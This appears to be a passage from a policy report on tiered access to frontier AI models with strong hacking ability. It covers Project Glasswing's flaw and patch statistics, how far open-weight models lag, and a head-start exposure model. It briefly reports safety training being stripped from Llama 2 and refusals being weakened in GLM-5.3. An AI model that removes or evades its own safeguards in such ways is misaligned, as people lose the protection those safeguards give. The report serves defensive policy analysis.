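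Chatham House sees two choices for countries that can't build such models themselves. They can align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access. Or they can work together, sharing information about threats and negotiating with AI companies as a bloc. The institute prefers cooperation, partly because alignment doesn't guarantee access in a crisis. Nine days after the institute published that warning, the Commerce letter ended access for America's allies along with everyone else.

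A ban based on nationality affects American organisations too. A water company in Ohio that employs a Canadian engineer would have to block her from using the model, even through another program. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such controls could cover internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to a restricted model. A small company may not know that it has these connections, which a large company can pay someone to trace.

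### Paying to widen access

Restricting attackers' access does not by itself help a hospital that can't use the model. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) accept that limited access can give defenders time, but say it also delays useful products, makes developers' claims harder to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without. If defenders waste the time, limiting access will have caused these problems without any benefit.

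One proposal is a government-backed effort modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production. The government would first choose which defenders to help, giving priority to services such as energy and water and to software that many organisations share. It would then pay for tools that suit a working hospital or power station, and send engineers to install them. A federal programme is already spending more than $40 million on finding and repairing flaws in hospital systems. The government could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give companies a reason to build them.

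Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the government to negotiate access for federal agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. They would include cheaper models as well as the most capable ones, because a defender protecting thousands of machines may need a tool it can afford to run every day. Kraprayoon co-wrote both proposals, so the agreement between them isn't independent support.

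The June order took a small step in this direction. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to make security tools, including frontier models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get. It also called for officials to look for existing grants that could fund work on AI tools for finding flaws.

The US government has financed the spread of a technology before. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports that in 1930 nearly 90% of American urban homes had electricity, compared with about 10% of farms, because power companies saw little profit in wiring farms. Years of federal loans narrowed the gap. But a security model is harder to use than electricity, because someone has to judge its findings and repair the flaws. The end of the buprenorphine waiver suggests that permission alone may change little, so the engineers in Ee and Kraprayoon's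 plan may matter more than the free access.

Somebody still has to choose who gets a subsidy. But a bad choice here does less damage than a bad choice about who may use the tool, because an organisation that is refused a subsidy can still buy the tool.

### What published criteria, appeals and audits would change

Applicants need to know the standard, whoever decides if they qualify. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may review powerful models before release, but wants published thresholds, time limits and someone accountable for the results. She cites export controls on encryption. For decades the government kept its assessment methods secret but published the key length at which its rules applied, so companies knew their obligations.

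An access programme could do the same by publishing what applicants must prove and keeping secret how it detects forged documents. Anthropic's tables of requirements already do some of this, but the government's framework doesn't. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the framework by September were the big ones, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that knows the rules can design its next model to meet them, while its smaller competitors have to guess what the rules are.

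Published criteria don't help an applicant if the person applying them gets it wrong. The June order created no rights that anyone could enforce against the government, so a hospital left off the list of trusted partners couldn't sue under it. Developers mostly offer rejected applicants a chance to reapply to the same company. In a real appeal, someone who hadn't made the first decision and didn't compete with the applicant would review the case and give written reasons by a deadline. The deadline matters because a firm that wins after nine months may already have lost its clients.

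Appeals correct individual mistakes, but favouritism may be visible only across many decisions. Suppose a developer admits 80% of applicants that already spend heavily on its products and 50% of equally qualified applicants that don't. No single rejected firm could discover this, but an auditor with all the files could. The auditor could also compare waiting times and check whether any admitted applicants were investors in the developer or whether officials had asked it to admit a particular customer.

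Neither the developers nor the White House has announced an audit of this kind. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Their announced task is to monitor the models' safety, which doesn't include checking whether the companies chose their customers fairly.

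## Whether tiers work when similar models can be downloaded

Choosing customers fairly does little for security if the people a developer turns away can download an equally capable model. An intruder can use that model without applying or being reviewed. An honest penetration tester has a contract and a reputation to protect, so she applies, waits for weeks and may still face refusals. Access tiers could therefore burden defenders more than the attackers they are meant to stop.

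SecureWorld's *Alert* raised this objection in the summer of 2026 about GLM‑5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It argued that restricting access to Mythos made sense only if the restrictions slowed adversaries' access to equivalent abilities, and that a free download suggested they hadn't. Later tests suggest the objection was premature for GLM‑5.2, but its successor came much closer to Mythos.

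### Why pilots and surgeons are different

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original. An unlicensed pilot needs an airliner, fuel, mechanics and a runway, and air traffic controllers will soon notice her. An unlicensed surgeon needs an operating theatre, an anaesthetist and a patient. The difficulty of getting these things is a large part of what keeps unqualified people out of both professions.

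Aviation and medicine have some of the same problem. People can buy or build small drones without telling a regulator, and drug dealers sell opioids without a DEA registration. Licensing works best where the equipment is scarce and the activity is hard to hide, but neither is true of running a downloaded model.

Open-weight models need powerful computers, but companies rent these out cheaply. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM‑5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4‑Pro, the latter two both Chinese models.

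### How far open models lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date when no model was clearly better than the best open-weight model available that day. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three in its earlier study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

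How far open models lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. The index also leaves out models with too few public results. These can include the models that companies hold back, which are the ones access tiers are for.

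AISI tested only hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, GLM‑5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. One network has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM‑5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

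AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also lack the active defenders that well-protected real networks have. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results may slightly underestimate them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM‑5.2 had similar overall abilities to a model released about six months earlier.

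These figures don't predict how long open models will take to match an unusually large advance. In a separate analysis of about fifteen hacking benchmarks, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. The Decoder reports that in a later test by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3, an open model from China's Moonshot AI, beat GLM‑5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks.

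### GLM‑5.3 approaches Mythos

Z.ai announced GLM‑5.3 on 14 August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), first gave it only to selected security partners. So even a company that publishes its models' weights saw a use for an access tier. By the start of October, anyone could download the model.

In Z.ai's own tests, GLM‑5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8% on the CyberGym benchmark) but well behind at turning them into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench). Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen note that nobody had independently verified these results. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that GLM‑5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks in a timed test, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

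Anthropic found a smaller gap in its own tests. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. The two companies' results don't conflict, because Anthropic used an older Mythos model and counted only complete exploits, whereas ExploitBench can also measure partial progress.

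Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in early April, so its lead on this test lasted between four and six months. In June, Anthropic still expected other companies to need another six to twelve months to produce such models. Anthropic also weakened GLM‑5.3's refusals while preserving most of the model's ordinary abilities. Anthropic has a commercial reason to warn people about open rivals, but little to gain from announcing that a free model nearly matches one of its own.

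Restricted models thus still seem to be ahead at exploiting flaws, but barely ahead at finding them. That favours tiers that limit access strictly for building attacks and more loosely for scanning. Anthropic already lets anyone use its general models to look for vulnerabilities in source code they own, according to Help Net Security.

### What defenders did with the time

Supporters of tiers can accept that open models will catch up and still argue that a few months' delay is valuable. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time", in which defenders with the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. Defenders can also keep their lead as newer closed models come out. By the time the public could download GLM‑5.3, approved defenders had Mythos 5.1. But any flaws left unrepaired are still there when the next generation of models arrives, so the value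 of the delay depends on how quickly defenders repair what they find.

Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos model, is the best test of tiered access so far. Its partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. By October, Anthropic had found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of the combined total were critical or high severity.

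The partners' figure comes from a survey. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that only 33 organisations supplied data, an average of about 3,900 flaws each. CNA reports that Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher. Glasswing had about 200 members, so the total would be about that much higher if the others had found roughly as many flaws each. The others may have found fewer, since the organisations that used Mythos most could also have been the most likely to respond.

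Punto Informatico reports that more than 9,300 patches followed, equal to about 7% of the number of reported flaws. One patch can fix several flaws, so the share repaired may be higher. But even if every patch had fixed a different serious flaw, more than 70% of the serious ones would have remained.

### The open-source backlog

Repair has been slowest in open-source software, which Anthropic counts separately. By May it had counted 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 of the more serious ones and judged over 90% to be real. According to SOFX, 97 flaws had been fixed by then.

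VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines Anthropic's public ledger as it stood on 2 November. The total had grown to 37,966 findings, but only 217 were listed as fixed, 15 more than in September. The resulting repair rate of about 0.6% is a little unfair, because people had checked only a minority of the findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* gives the numbers for a better comparison. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, maintainers had received about 5,080 findings and fixed roughly 4% of them.

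The ledger probably omits some fixes. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity found in September that Anthropic claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard when the ledger listed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but his figures come largely from Anthropic's own records. Even if the true number of fixes were double the ledger's count, most of the backlog would remain.

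Some of the backlog may not be worth fixing. The maintainer of curl, a tool that transfers data between computers, checked 25 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were minor. Among the flaws whose severity ratings Garrity could compare, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. The flaws may never have been very useful to attackers, or defenders may have repaired them in time. We can't tell which from this figure, and it excludes the thousands of flaws that Anthropic hasn't made public.

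Companies with paid engineers have done better at patching flaws. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find and patch 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. According to Anthropic, one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they couldn't keep up.

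It is also unclear how much of this work required a restricted model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic withholds the details. HotHardware notes that customers of Claude Security patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, which is publicly available. Glasswing had no comparison group of similar companies without Mythos, which would have helped settle the question.

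### When four months are enough

Suppose some widely used software has 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders find them all on the day they get a new model. Attackers get a similar model later. Each month that a flaw stays unfixed while attackers can find it counts as one flaw-month of exposure. All the numbers are invented.

| Repairs per month | Head start | Flaws open when attackers get the model | Exposure with no head start | Exposure with the head start | Reduction |
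|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 months | 200 | 2,500 | 100 | 96% |
| 100 | 4 months | 600 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 64% |
| 50 | 4 months | 800 | 10,000 | 6,400 | 36% |
| 50 | 8 months | 600 | 10,000 | 3,600 | 64% |
| 20 | 4 months | 920 | 25,000 | 21,160 | 15% |

If defenders repair flaws at a steady rate, the number of open flaws falls in a straight line, and total exposure is the area of the triangle under that line. If defenders repair a share p of the flaws before attackers get the model, this head start removes 1 − (1 − p)² of the exposure. At 200 repairs a month, p is 0.8 and the head start removes 96% of the exposure. At 20 a month, p is 0.08 and it removes about 15%.

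At 50 repairs a month, doubling either the repair rate or the head start raises the reduction from 36% to 64%. But doubling the repair rate leaves half as much exposure as doubling the head start, because repairs also continue faster after attackers get the model. Funding maintainers may therefore achieve more than tighter vetting. In August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source projects with security, although credits pay for more AI use and can't give volunteers more time.

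The example overstates the benefit of a head start in some ways. Attackers can study a published patch to learn what it fixed, and a patch protects nobody until users install it. Defenders outside the programme also can't use the restricted model during those months.

### The case for closed weights and the case for open ones

Developers of frontier models could lengthen the head start by agreeing not to publish weights. Toh and Jain would forbid public downloads in their top tier, while allowing open weights for educational models and some research models. Besides the loss of control over each copy, their main reason is that a safety test applies only to the version tested. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, an older Meta model, for less than $200 of computing. Other people can then alter, combine and republish the results, so the original tests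 are weak evidence about the models people end up running.

One argument for open weights is that they give users independence and privacy. A security researcher who has promised her client confidentiality can run a model on her own machine without a developer keeping her prompts. A downloaded model would also have kept working in June 2026, when a government letter led Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos. Toh and Jain accept that open weights help with independent audits, reproducible research and languages that large companies neglect. AISI needs model weights for some of its safety research.

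Publishing a model can't be undone, which is a good reason for caution with the first one to reach a dangerous ability. That reason is weaker once somebody has published a comparable model, because keeping the next one closed prevents less harm but burdens legitimate users just as much. Toh and Jain concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless. They claim only that their scheme would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, and even that would need regulators in the United States and China to cooperate.

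AI developers could compromise by delaying publication of a model's weights. During its restricted release, Z.ai listed 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects. If AI developers waited until maintainers had fixed such flaws, the public could get the weights at less risk. At current repair rates, though, the wait could be longer than a company with competitors would accept.

Providers could loosen a hosted model's tiers for a restricted task when a downloadable model can do it equally well, because refusing unverified users then mostly inconveniences honest people. Some friction may still be worth keeping, since a sacked employee acting in anger might not bother to find another model.

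### Biology has no general patch

Nobody can patch the human immune system the way a software company can send one fix to millions of machines. Vaccines come closest, but they are slow. Even the first widely tested Covid‑19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, won authorisation almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and billions of people still had to get the injections. Defenders also can't prepare a specific vaccine for a pathogen that nobody has made yet.

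A four-month head start would therefore achieve much less in biology. Governments could use the time to improve disease surveillance or stockpile protective equipment, but most people would still be vulnerable when the four months ended. Restrictions on dangerous biological help would have to last for years, so publishing the weights of a model that could provide it would be harder to justify than in cybersecurity.

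AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields, so the lag of four to seven months may not apply to biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models beat its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60%. But the Boston laboratory trial showed that answering questions isn't the same as making a virus. Making one also takes materials and practical skill, which gives society a defence that it mostly lacks in cybersecurity.

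That defence also works against users of downloaded models, because companies that make DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer before they ship it, whichever model the customer used. A developer that wants to publish weights can also leave the most dangerous biological material out of the training data, so that users can extract less of it from the model. A determined expert could still put some of it back with further training.
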